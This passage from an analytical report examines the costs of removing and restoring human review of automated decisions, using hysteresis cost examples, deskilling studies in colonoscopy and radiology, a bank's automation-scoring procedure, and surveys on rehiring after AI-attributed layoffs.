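However, injury statistics leave out some mistakes that a supervisor could easily catch. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. An attentive person behind the wheel would probably have stopped at the closure. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets, according to Fortune. Waymo says nobody was hurt, so the episode adds nothing to its injury rate. Its safety comparison also covers only surface streets, not freeways.

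## What it costs to restore human judgment

A company can stop reviewing an automated system's decisions in an afternoon, by switching off the approval step and dismissing or reassigning the reviewers. To bring review back, it has to find people, train them, give them working tools and wait while they learn. Removing review also saves money immediately, while the resulting errors may take years to surface. A company that restores review has to pay for it before seeing the benefit.

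### What a company has to rebuild

The most obvious cost is recruitment and training. Ni (2026) warns in *AI is speeding workforce turnover* that hiring from outside also undermines the trust of existing staff. Ni runs the Chinese business of Adecco, which sells staffing services, so Ni isn't a neutral source. New reviewers usually learn from experienced ones, and after deep staff cuts there may be nobody left to teach them.

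The company may also have to rebuild procedures and software. Suppose a lender's staff used to check its automated loan decisions, using a screen that showed the applicant's documents and a button that blocked the loan. After they leave, engineers delete the screen, marketing promises customers an answer within a minute, and the payment system starts sending the money as soon as the software approves a loan. To bring the reviewers back, the lender has to rebuild the screen, change the payment system and break its promise to customers. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues expect the cost of reversal to grow in this way as an organisation becomes more dependent on its automated system.

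The cost of lost knowledge is harder to estimate. Among hiring managers who said they had reinstated jobs cut because of AI, 40 percent told Robert Half that the jobs needed institutional knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace (Hong, 2026, *‘AI rebounding’*).

Much of this knowledge is missing from company records. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026), Nita Chhinzer, who teaches management at the University of Guelph, says that job descriptions often list only tasks. She estimates that half of job performance depends on other things, such as spotting problems and taking initiative. A company that recruits from its old job descriptions could fill every vacancy and still lack anyone who knows which supplier's invoices are usually wrong.

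Ford had this problem with its departed engineers, whereas Commonwealth Bank mostly avoided it by reversing its decision before the staff had left.

### What returning workers want

Rehiring former reviewers avoids much of the training, but they may ask for better terms. SHL, which sells employee assessments, published a survey on this in October 2026. SHL's contractor questioned 1,029 employed adults in the US and 1,007 in the UK in June and July, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Rebounding* (2026).

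*AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) reports that before returning, 51 percent of workers replaced by AI would want a substantial pay rise, 42 percent assurances about job security, and 40 percent openness about AI's part in their future role (people could evidently name more than one condition). Only 8 percent would not return under any circumstances, according to Canadian HR Reporter.

Press accounts disagree about whom these percentages describe. Canadian HR Reporter applies them to workers in general, but Tilo and Hong apply them to people whom AI had replaced. Hong says that group was 16 percent of the sample, or about 326 people. If the percentages describe that group, the 8 percent who would refuse are about 26 people, and the 51 percent has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points even if the sample was random.

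The survey probably understates how many people a company can't get back, because it covered only people with jobs. It would have missed experts who retired after being laid off, and the most experienced reviewers are the most likely to have retired. It may also overstate the pay that returning workers get, since people can ask for a large rise and settle for a small one. Tilo reports that the research firm Gartner also expects rehiring to cost more, but this is a forecast.

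Of the three conditions, a pay rise adds to a company's costs every year, while openness about AI adds little, provided that managers know what the AI will do. Job security should make the restored review last longer, because a company that guarantees reviewers their jobs for five years will find it harder to cut them again. But managers who know they can't easily undo the decision may be slower to rehire anyone.

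### A worked example of hysteresis

Suppose a company employs ten reviewers at $100,000 a year each, so removing them saves $1 million a year. Rebuilding the team later would have a one-time cost of $0.6 million, half for recruitment and training and half for tools and procedures. If the company spreads this over three years without interest, it comes to $0.2 million a year.

Let L be the yearly losses from errors that the reviewers would prevent, C the yearly cost of the team, K the one-off cost of rebuilding it, and T the number of years over which the company spreads that cost. The company then

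- removes review if L < C, or $1.0 million;
- restores review if L > C + K/T, or $1.2 million.

If expected losses are between $1.0 million and $1.2 million, the company's decision depends on what it did before:

| Year | Expected losses without review | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.1 million | Keeps its reviewers |
| 2 | $0.8 million | Removes them |
| 3 | $1.1 million | Carries on without them |
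| 4 | $1.3 million | Rebuilds the team |
| 5 | $1.1 million | Keeps its reviewers |

The risk is the same in years 1, 3 and 5, but the company has no reviewers in year 3 because its managers would have to spend $1.2 million to prevent $1.1 million in errors.

The gap shrinks as T grows. A manager who expects to need the reviewers for only one year has to recover the whole $0.6 million in that year, so the threshold for restoring them rises to $1.6 million. Over ten years, the threshold would be $1.06 million. Fast progress in AI can therefore discourage a company from rebuilding its team even while the current system makes expensive mistakes, because managers may expect the next version to make fewer.

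The example also assumes that the company bears all the losses. If customers bore half of them and the company ignored that half, it would restore review only if total losses exceeded $2.4 million, and would remove review whenever they were below $2.0 million.

Dismissing people costs nothing in the example, but severance pay would make the company less likely to remove review. If severance cost $0.3 million, spread over three years, the company would save only $0.9 million a year and would remove review only if expected losses were below that. In the example, the company also decides to cut the team without considering that it might have to rebuild it. A more cautious manager would wait for expected losses to fall further before cutting.

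Higher pay for returning reviewers raises the threshold for rehiring them. If all ten came back with a 10 percent raise, the team would cost $1.1 million a year, and expected losses would have to exceed $1.3 million to justify rehiring them.

Finally, the company is assumed to know its expected losses. In practice, reviewers are often the people who find the errors, so its estimate of those losses becomes less reliable once they leave.

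### Keeping a small trained team

The company could narrow the gap by keeping two of its ten reviewers. Suppose they check a random fifth of the decisions and prevent a fifth of the losses. They would also keep the review software in use, so the company wouldn't have to rebuild it.

Restoring full review now means adding eight people, who cost $0.8 million a year. Recruiting and training them costs $0.24 million once, or $0.08 million a year over three years. They would prevent the remaining four-fifths of the losses, so they are worth hiring only if 0.8 × L exceeds $0.88 million, that is, if L exceeds $1.1 million. The company would still cut from ten reviewers to two when L fell below $1.0 million, as before. Keeping two reviewers therefore halves the gap between the thresholds for cutting and rehiring, from $0.2 million to $0.1 million.

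The two reviewers cost $200,000 a year. If expected losses are $0.9 million, they prevent $180,000 in losses, so the company pays a net $20,000 a year to avoid $360,000 in rebuilding costs later. If the AI improves and expected losses fall to $0.2 million, the reviewers prevent only $40,000, and the net cost rises to $160,000 a year. A manager looking for savings would be tempted to cut them too, which might be reasonable if the system is likely to stay that good.

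Because the two reviewers check a random sample, they also give the company a continuing estimate of the error rate. If the system got worse, managers would learn of it without waiting for complaints.

### Whether people lose the skill

Restored reviewers may be worse than the original team if they are new to the job or if years of relying on AI have weakened their judgment. The example so far does not account for this.

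The best-known evidence on this second possibility comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer). Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to detect these growths (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025). The centres used the AI only on some days, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

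The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The drop of six percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

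But this was an observational study, and something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, and the decline remained. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that they didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If the doctors were busier and hurried through their examinations, they could have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

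According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), critics also object that other measures did not decline significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell 20 percent, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the drop only just missed statistical significance. The main measure fell by almost the same proportion, 21 percent. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed the same, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a large change.

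A newer trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of examinations before they used AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped using it, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but most of this apparent gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors.

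The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that people may regain any skill they lost once they work without AI again. If so, reviewers at a company restoring human judgment might need only a period of practice.

The Norwegian result is less reassuring about people who depend heavily on AI, because the experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it and so may never have relied on it much. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than five millimetres, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

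Longer exposure to AI doesn't necessarily make doctors worse at detection without it. Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline over three years, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes as reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may naturally improve over such a long period, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

In all of these studies, the doctors kept doing colonoscopies. A dismissed reviewer may do no reviewing for years, so the studies could understate the loss. The doctors also performed the task themselves, whereas a reviewer has to recognise errors in a machine's work. Pilots may be a closer comparison. Margondai and colleagues cite Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and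 decide what to do next.

Even a moderate loss of skill would make restoring review less attractive. Suppose the ten restored reviewers caught a fifth fewer errors than the original team, about the size of the Polish decline. They would prevent only 80 percent of L, so L would have to exceed $1.5 million ($1.2 million ÷ 0.8) for restoring review to be worthwhile. The loss of skill would add $0.3 million to the threshold, more than recruitment, training and new tools combined.

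### Whether reviewers catch AI's mistakes

Reviewers with all their old skills may still miss errors when they can see the AI's answer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Rodríguez Arias and colleagues cite, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect. He also argued that the policies can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person in charge of checking it.

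Newer experiments in medicine mostly support his first point. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several of them. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80 to 20 percent.

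A company that replaces its departed experts with beginners could therefore lose much of its protection against AI errors, even if beginners do almost as well when the AI is right. The exact figures probably don't apply to normal work, because the AI's suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than a real system's would be, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

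People can also miss errors when the AI gives no warning. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening specialists read 60 examinations with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, they typically caught 71 percent on their own but only 39 percent with the AI. They may have taken the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong.

Training may not be enough to restore human judgment. Researchers gave 44 doctors access to a language model's suggestions after all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half of the doctors received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. The course may still have helped somewhat, but the experiment couldn't test this because every doctor had taken it.

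Other errors are almost impossible to detect one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that was supposed to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of the cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. A doctor sees only a few of these alerts and can't easily tell how the model performs overall. Having more doctors check individual alerts would help less than having one person compare the alerts with what later happened to the patients.

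Human review can work well with AI when the task is narrow and the reviewer can easily check the answer. Sánchez also covers a Swedish trial of 105,934 women whose mammograms were read either with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. Screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI-supported group. A hospital with these results would have little reason to restore all the reading it had cut, and a recovery share well below 1 would not mean that patients were less safe.

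### Scoring the cost before automating

A company could consider these costs before it dismisses anyone. In July 2026, Rodríguez Arias and colleagues at the AI lab of the bank Santander proposed a procedure for this. The company first checks that automating a job would save at least 15 percent. It then scores the job from 0 to 1 on four risks: lost knowledge, reduced ability to cope with failures, exposure to regulation, and lost public trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any of them rules out full automation. Depending on which risk scored that high, the company keeps the human role, has a person supervise the AI, or lets the AI assist a person who makes the decision. A job that scores below 0.70 on all four risks can be fully automated only if its weighted average is also below 0.60.

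The cost of bringing oversight back is part of the score for exposure to regulation:

exposure = 0.4 × consequences + 0.4 × jurisdiction + 0.2 × reversal.

The consequences score includes whether the job affects customers, and the jurisdiction score covers how strictly regulators treat the job. The reversal score is the estimated cost of reintroducing human oversight divided by €500,000, capped at 1.

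This formula gives reversal costs very little influence. They can add at most 0.2 to a score that has to reach 0.70, so they can't stop automation by themselves. Because of the cap, a job that would cost €5 million to restore gets the same reversal score as one that would cost €500,000. In the paper's example, a British loan-approval job with a reversal cost of €200,000 scores about 0.85. If reversal were free, it would score about 0.77, and the recommendation would still be to let the AI decide under human supervision.

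The score for lost knowledge captures more of the difficulty. It rises with the experience and training a job requires, and is higher if only a few people know how to do the work. In one of the paper's made-up examples, a senior engineer reviews major software designs. The job takes ten years to learn, and 80 percent of the cases are exceptions to the usual rules. It scores 0.80, so the company should keep the human role.

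Nobody has yet shown that the weights are right. Staff at the Santander lab agreed on them in early 2026 using their own judgment and earlier research, without fitting them to the results of past automation. The lab is comparing the scores with historical decisions but has no results yet. It did test how far the 0.70 threshold could rise before its recommendations changed, and the three example jobs that failed a test would still fail if it were 14 percent higher. Small changes in the threshold therefore don't matter much for those examples, but this doesn't show that high-scoring jobs are harder to restore. The lab also hasn't measured whether two people would give the same job similar scores.

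The procedure can also recommend automating a job now and reconsidering in three years if the job's risk is likely to grow. The lab hasn't yet built this feature into its software. By the second assessment, the former reviewers may have retired or found other work, and restoring review could cost much more than the original estimate. Keeping a small team of reviewers until then would make the second assessment more useful, because the company could still act on it.

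A separate warning appears when AI handles at least 80 percent of the working time in a process, unless the law requires human involvement in at least one step. The lab makes this exception because it treats that step as a point from which the company could recover. But an employee could meet the requirement by approving whatever the AI recommends, and the company would still get no warning.

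## How common reversals are

Nobody has measured how often organisations reverse AI automation. The firmest figure comes from company staff records, which show that employers rehire about 5 percent of people laid off for any reason. In one large survey, about a third of managers who had cut jobs because of AI said they had since refilled the same or similar jobs. Both figures are about staffing, and the best-known surveys didn't ask organisations whether they had stopped checking an AI system's work and later started again.

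### What a rate needs

To measure how common reversals are, a researcher has to count the reversals, count the cuts that organisations made because of AI, and decide how long to wait for a reversal after each cut. News stories usually supply only the first count, which isn't enough to calculate a rate. In an invented example, journalists find 30 companies that brought people back. The reversal rate would be 30 percent if 100 companies had cut jobs because of AI, but only 6 percent if 500 had.

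Including recent job cuts can make reversals look rarer than they are, because companies need time to regret a decision. Suppose 100 companies have cut jobs and 12 have reversed the cuts, a rate of 12 percent. If 60 of the cuts are less than six months old and reversals usually take more than a year, all 12 reversals probably come from the other 40 companies. The rate among those 40, which have had more time to change their minds, is then 30 percent.

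Most real cuts are very recent. Hong reports figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced US job cuts, showing that employers cited AI in 54,836 cuts in 2025 and 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026. More than two-thirds of these cuts were therefore announced in 2026. Commonwealth Bank changed course within weeks, but Ford took about four years, so many reversals of the 2026 cuts may still be to come.

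Five companies have published figures that journalists often quote together, although they measure different things.

| Company and what it sells | Who or what it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SHL, employee assessments | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK, June–July 2026 | 16% said an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back |
| Robert Half, staffing | More than 2,000 US hiring managers, April 2026 | 32% of those whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI had refilled the same or similar jobs |
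| Careerminds, help for laid-off workers | 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs, February 2026 | 68% of organisations with AI-led layoffs had refilled at least a quarter of the jobs |
| Orgvue, workforce-planning software | More than 1,000 business leaders, published April 2025 | 39% had cut jobs because of AI, and 55% of those said they had decided wrongly |
| Visier, workforce analytics | Records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies, published November 2025 | Employers rehired 5.3% of the people they laid off |

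All five companies sell services to employers that are hiring, planning or cutting staff, and most of them benefit if employers believe that hasty AI layoffs are expensive. Visier had the least room to influence its result, because it counted events in staff records instead of asking a survey question.

### SHL's 19 percent

SHL's most quoted number is that 19 percent of Americans have been through what it calls "AI rebounding". The headline of Hong's article gives this as a share of US workers whom AI had replaced, but the article's text and SmarterArticles give it as a share of all American respondents. The totals fit the second reading. The UK figure was 13 percent, and combining the two in proportion to the 1,029 Americans and 1,007 Britons surveyed gives 16 percent of the whole sample, which matches Hong's combined figure.

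Read correctly, SHL's figure does not give a reversal rate, because it leaves out how many people lost their jobs to AI and were never asked back. The headline wrongly implies something close to a reversal rate, with employers asking 19 of every 100 Americans replaced by AI to return.

The correct reading is also very hard to believe. The US has roughly 160 million employed people, and 19 percent of them is about 30 million. *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* cites an official count of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026, or about 23 million a year at that rate. SHL's result would therefore mean that AI had replaced more people than US employers dismiss in a year for all reasons combined, and that their employers had then wanted all of them back. Employers blamed AI for only about 176,000 job cuts between January 2025 and October 2026.

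Some respondents probably interpreted the question loosely. A worker might say yes if AI took over some tasks for a month and a manager then handed them back. Others probably answered carelessly, which distorts the result most when the true share is small. If one person in 1,000 had had this experience and one in ten ticked "yes" without thinking, about 99 percent of the yes answers would be wrong.

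When the polling company Gallup asked people who were unemployed because of a layoff to explain in their own words why they had lost their jobs, only 1 percent named AI or automation as the main reason. Gallup surveyed people who were still out of work and SHL surveyed people with jobs, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. James and Pendell, who work for Gallup, also note that AI may have caused some of the layoffs that workers attributed to restructuring or cost-cutting. But these factors seem much too small to explain the gap between the two surveys.

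SHL also asked about invitations to return, which some workers may have declined. Its survey is more useful for learning what returning workers want than for estimating how many there are.

### Managers who refilled jobs

Robert Half's survey comes closer to giving a rate, because it has a suitable denominator. Hong describes the 32 percent as a share of hiring managers whose organisations had eliminated jobs because of AI. IBISWorld's *The Doorman Fallacy* describes it in nearly the same way and adds that the figure was 44 percent in finance. In Canada, where Robert Half surveyed 1,365 hiring managers, the share was 34 percent, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*.

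Robert Half's own *The AI hiring paradox* says that "3 in 10 employers" eliminated positions after adopting AI and later added them back, which sounds like three in ten of all employers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) repeats that version, and Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, applies the 32 percent to US hiring managers in general.

The broader and narrower versions can't both be right. Together they would mean that 94 percent of employers had cut jobs because of AI, since the 30 percent of all employers that cut jobs and refilled them would be 32 percent of those that had cut. Orgvue put the share that had cut jobs at 39 percent. If that is right, Robert Half's result would mean that about 12 percent of all employers had reversed a cut.

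Even the narrower version counts managers, not jobs. A manager who cut 50 jobs and refilled one counts as much as a manager who refilled all 50. The survey probably also overstates how common reversals are, because its respondents were people who hire. If a company automated a whole department and dismissed its manager too, nobody from that department was left to answer.

Robert Half's *Two-thirds of U.S. employers plan to increase hiring in second half* (2026) says that the company wrote the April survey and an independent research firm conducted it. Using an outside firm protects against invented answers, but Robert Half is a staffing company and could still have written questions that suit its business.

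Robert Half also asked managers why they had refilled the jobs, and apparently let them give more than one reason. In the US, 39 percent cited increased business demand, which can happen even if the AI works as well as the company hoped. Another 38 percent said the jobs had needed more human oversight and quality control than expected.

Of the managers who had cut jobs, 32 percent refilled some, and 38 percent of those gave oversight as a reason. So about 12 percent of managers who had cut jobs refilled some at least partly for oversight, which is a rough upper limit on the share who restored review. The true share is probably lower, because some managers may have meant careful work rather than supervision of an AI. Others may have hired people to check AI output that nobody had checked before, which is new oversight rather than a return of the old kind.

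Much checking may also happen without anyone being hired to do it. In a separate Robert Half survey of 1,005 Canadian workers, those who used generative AI said that a third of the time they spent on a task went to checking and refining the result. This is a form of human oversight, but the checker is also the person who wanted the task finished.

Careerminds found far more rehiring than Robert Half. *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 32.7 percent of organisations with AI-led layoffs had refilled between a quarter and half of the jobs, and another 35.6 percent had refilled more than half. The rest had refilled less than a quarter. If all the organisations had cut the same number of jobs, they would have refilled at least 26 percent of them (0.327 × 25 + 0.356 × 50), and about 60 percent if each organisation were at the top of its range.

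Careerminds surveyed only people who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months, so these organisations would have had to reverse them within a year, which seems unlikely for such a large share. HR professionals may have counted any hiring after the layoffs, including hiring for other teams or to replace people who had left voluntarily.

### What staff records show

Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) was the first to report Visier's rehiring rate of 5.3 percent. The rate covers all layoffs, including those at factories that dismiss workers in a slump and call them back when orders recover. Jacobs reports in *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees as AI falls short* that the rate has been growing, and takes this as a sign that AI isn't replacing people as fast as some executives expected. The increase could also reflect an improving economy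 or a shortage of qualified applicants. Andrea Derler, a principal at Visier, was more careful and called AI a "very convenient explanation for layoffs".

Visier counts people who return to their old employer, while Robert Half counts managers who refill a job with anyone. These counts can differ even when a reversal succeeds. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* reports that when Commonwealth Bank cancelled its 45 job cuts, Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked there for 25 years, chose not to return. If the bank gave her job to someone else, it refilled the job without rehiring her.

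The measures can differ widely. Suppose 100 managers each cut ten jobs, 1,000 in all. Later, 32 of them refill two jobs each, and 53 of the 64 people hired are former employees.

- 32 percent of the managers have refilled a job.
- The managers have refilled 6.4 percent of the jobs.
- 5.3 percent of the people who were laid off have returned.

Robert Half reported the first of these and Visier the last, so both figures could be right. The second is the most useful for human oversight because it shows how much of the lost capacity came back, but nobody has published it.

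### Regret, plans and forecasts

By Orgvue's figures, about 21 percent of all the leaders it surveyed had cut jobs because of AI and thought they had decided wrongly. The survey measures regret, which doesn't always lead to rehiring. A director may think the company dismissed the wrong people or moved too fast, and still not want more staff. As with the bank in the hysteresis example, the mistake may also be too expensive to undo.

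Gartner has published three forecasts that are easy to confuse. In one, from June 2025, it predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations that had expected to cut their customer service workforce significantly would abandon those plans (Gartner, 2025). A company that drops a plan hasn't removed anyone, so it has nothing to reverse. ITPro later presented what seems to be this forecast as research showing that half of companies intended to abandon their plans. Gartner had also polled 163 customer service leaders, and 95 percent planned to keep human agents. However, a company that planned to keep only five of its 500 agents could give the same answer.

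Gartner (2026) predicted in February that by 2027, half of the companies that blamed AI for job cuts would hire people for similar work under different job titles. In a survey of 321 customer service leaders included in the same announcement, only 20 percent had reduced their number of agents because of AI. If half of those rehired, about 10 percent of customer service departments would have reversed a cut.

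Another Gartner study found that workforce cuts were much more common. Fortune (2026) reports that 80 percent of the organisations in the study that had piloted AI or autonomous technology had reduced their workforce. If half of those rehired, 40 percent of the organisations with pilots would have reversed a cut. The two studies cover different groups, so a forecast that "half will rehire" means little unless the group is known.

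The third forecast, which Gartner (2026) made in September, is that by 2029, 30 percent of employees laid off because AI replaced them "will need to be rehired". A company can need its former staff and never rehire them, yet by October Tilo was reporting that they would be rehired. Gartner presented the forecast that month alongside a five-phase framework for workforce planning, so it was describing a problem and a remedy it could offer its clients.

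US employers have attributed 176,000 job cuts to AI since the start of 2025. If Gartner's figure of 30 percent is right, about 53,000 of those jobs would come back. At Visier's rate, about 9,000 people would return. Gartner's announcements don't show how it calculated any of its percentages, so readers can't tell whether the 30 percent is more than an informed guess.

Forrester predicted in late 2025 that employers would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they attributed to AI. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) adds that Forrester expected most companies to use the opportunity to switch to cheaper workers abroad, so the work would return to humans but not to the people who had been laid off.

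### Errors in both directions

Published cases miss reversals that companies prefer not to discuss. Lucy Beaumont, an SHL executive, told Bussewitz that shareholders may have welcomed the original cuts, so managers have to admit quietly that they weren't ready. Rehiring is harder to spot when it happens under new job titles, through contractors or in offices abroad. Restored human checks are even harder to see from outside, since a manager can add an approval step without advertising a job.

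Journalists also over-report the reversals they hear about. Many articles cite Klarna, Ford and Commonwealth Bank, though Klarna told Fortune it had directly hired only a "small number" of skilled people for customer service. Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs and Ford's 350 engineers together equal about 0.3 percent of the US job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first ten months of 2026. Reporters have much less to write about when a company automates a job and is satisfied with the result.

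The number of job cuts caused by AI is as uncertain as the number of reversals. Tilo reports that employers cited AI in about 21 percent of the US job cuts they announced in 2026. Only 1 percent of the laid-off workers Gallup surveyed gave it as the main reason. Employers may know something their workers don't, but they also have a motive to exaggerate AI's role. In a Resume.org survey reported by the New Jersey business association NJBIA, 59 percent of 1,000 hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial trouble. Gartner analyst Kathy Ross said that wider economic conditions had influenced most of the recent job cuts.

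Some companies cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do later. Nita Chhinzer of the University of Guelph told Canadian HR Reporter that this may be one of the first times employers have made such cuts before achieving any savings. AI had not taken over the work in these cases, so a company that refills the jobs is correcting a forecast. Its reversal is weak evidence on whether people return once an AI system is running.

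When employers wrongly blame AI for job cuts, the published reversal rate can be too high or too low. Suppose employers blame AI for 500 cuts, AI caused only 200 of them, and employers later reverse 30 of the 500. The published rate is 6 percent. If 20 of the 30 reversals were of cuts AI caused, the true rate is 20 out of 200, or 10 percent. If only five were, and employers reversed the other 25 cuts because sales had recovered, the true rate is 2.5 percent.

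### Lesser-known cases

Lists of AI reversals often include companies that brought back very little. The last column of this table shows what each company brought back, based only on the events or statements in the middle column. It leaves out anything the company did later.

| Company | What happened | What returned |
|---|---|---|
| McDonald's | In 2024, ended a test of AI order-taking at more than 100 US drive-throughs | Staff: employees took the orders again |
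| Taco Bell | In August 2025, said it was rethinking where to use AI ordering and that employees might need to monitor it | Possibly review |
| IBM | In February 2026, said it would triple entry-level hiring in the US | Unclear: new staff, perhaps in different jobs |
| Duolingo | In April 2025, said it would gradually stop using contractors for work AI could do; the chief executive softened the message in May | Neither |
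| Salesforce | In September 2025, its chief executive said it had gone from 9,000 support staff to about 5,000 | Neither |
| Meta | In May 2026, laid off 10 percent of its workforce and did not go ahead with deeper cuts it had explored | Neither: it dropped a plan |

McDonald's is the clearest staff reversal of the six. The reversal was easy because the restaurants still had employees who knew how to take an order. Taco Bell comes closest to a review reversal. Its employees would let the AI take orders and step in when it struggled, for instance when the restaurant was busy. But the company said it would advise restaurants to do this, so the amount of monitoring may vary widely.

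IBM's case has been exaggerated as it has been retold. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) reports that IBM cut 8,000 workers to introduce automation in 2023 and later rehired some of them, but it doesn't say how many or give a source. The 8,000 figure may come from a prediction by IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna. He said in May 2023 that AI could replace about 7,800 back-office jobs over five years, with part of the reduction coming from vacancies the company would leave unfilled.

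IBM's more recent statements don't describe a retreat from automation. Illingworth notes that the company's AI system now answers 94 percent of HR questions without passing them to a person. Nickle LaMoreaux, who runs HR at IBM, said that the extra entry-level hiring was for "all these jobs that we're being told AI can do". Her remark suggests that IBM still wants people for work that others expect to automate, but it doesn't show that people have taken back the HR questions or begun to check the system's answers.

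Duolingo's case shows how a change of tone can be mistaken for a reversal. In response to public criticism, its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said he did not see AI as replacing the company's employees. But the original announcement had been about contractors, and he did not promise to bring any back.

### Jobs that nobody filled

All of these figures cover only layoffs or eliminated jobs. Employers can also reduce human work through attrition, by not replacing people who resign or retire, as Klarna did with much of its workforce. Declines from attrition may be far larger than the layoffs that employers blame on AI.

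Research on young workers suggests that AI may already be reducing hiring in this way. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a notable fall in employment since 2022 among early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Employment of older workers in those two occupations held steady or grew, as one would expect if employers kept experienced staff and hired fewer beginners. SIEPR adds that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the US and the UK.

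Even a small percentage drop in hiring affects many people. James and Pendell cite 5.5 million hires in the US in March 2026. At that rate, a 1 percent drop would mean 55,000 fewer hires each month, or 550,000 over ten months. This is more than four times the number of job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first ten months of 2026, and none of it would appear in a count of layoffs.

The same can happen to people who check automated decisions. Suppose a lender has 100 loan reviewers, loses 15 percent of them each year and replaces none. After three years it has 61, having lost 39 without dismissing anyone. Those losses wouldn't appear in Challenger's count, and the lender's managers could truthfully tell Robert Half that they had eliminated no jobs because of AI. If the lender later hired ten reviewers, its recovery share would be about 0.26, but outsiders would see only ordinary recruitment.

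Attrition is easier to reverse than a mass layoff at first, because the lender still has 61 people who can train newcomers and it can start hiring again at any time. Reversal gets harder as the years pass. The people who left chose other jobs or retired, so the lender has no laid-off reviewers to call back. It also will not have recent recruits with five years' experience of its own loans, because it stopped hiring beginners.

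## What reversals show about oversight under competition

Michigan returned fraud decisions to humans, and Uber put a second operator back in its test cars. These reversals rule out a strict ratchet, in which lost oversight never returns, for those two kinds of work. They don't rule out hysteresis, because oversight can still return late, only in part, or under compulsion, as it appears to have done in several of the known cases.

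But late, partial and forced returns can also happen under free adjustment, where oversight follows present conditions. To tell this apart from hysteresis, a researcher has to compare the level of oversight before the cut with the level after the return, and AI capability, costs and rivals' behaviour have to be the same at both times. None of the cases allows this comparison, mainly because AI kept improving.

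### Why partial and forced returns are hard to interpret

A firm can rehire only some of the reviewers it cut and still show no hysteresis, if it now needs fewer of them. Suppose an insurer has 100 people reviewing an automated system that gets 5 percent of claims wrong. It removes all of them, regrets this two years later and hires 40, so its recovery share is 0.4. If the system now gets only 2 percent of claims wrong, and the insurer needs reviewers in proportion to its error rate, it needs 100 × 2/5, or 40. That is the number it would have now if it had matched reviewers to the error rate all along.

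If the insurer had hired only 15 people, it would be 25 short. This shortfall is a better sign of hysteresis than the recovery share:

shortfall = reviewers the organisation would employ now if it had never cut them − reviewers it employs now.

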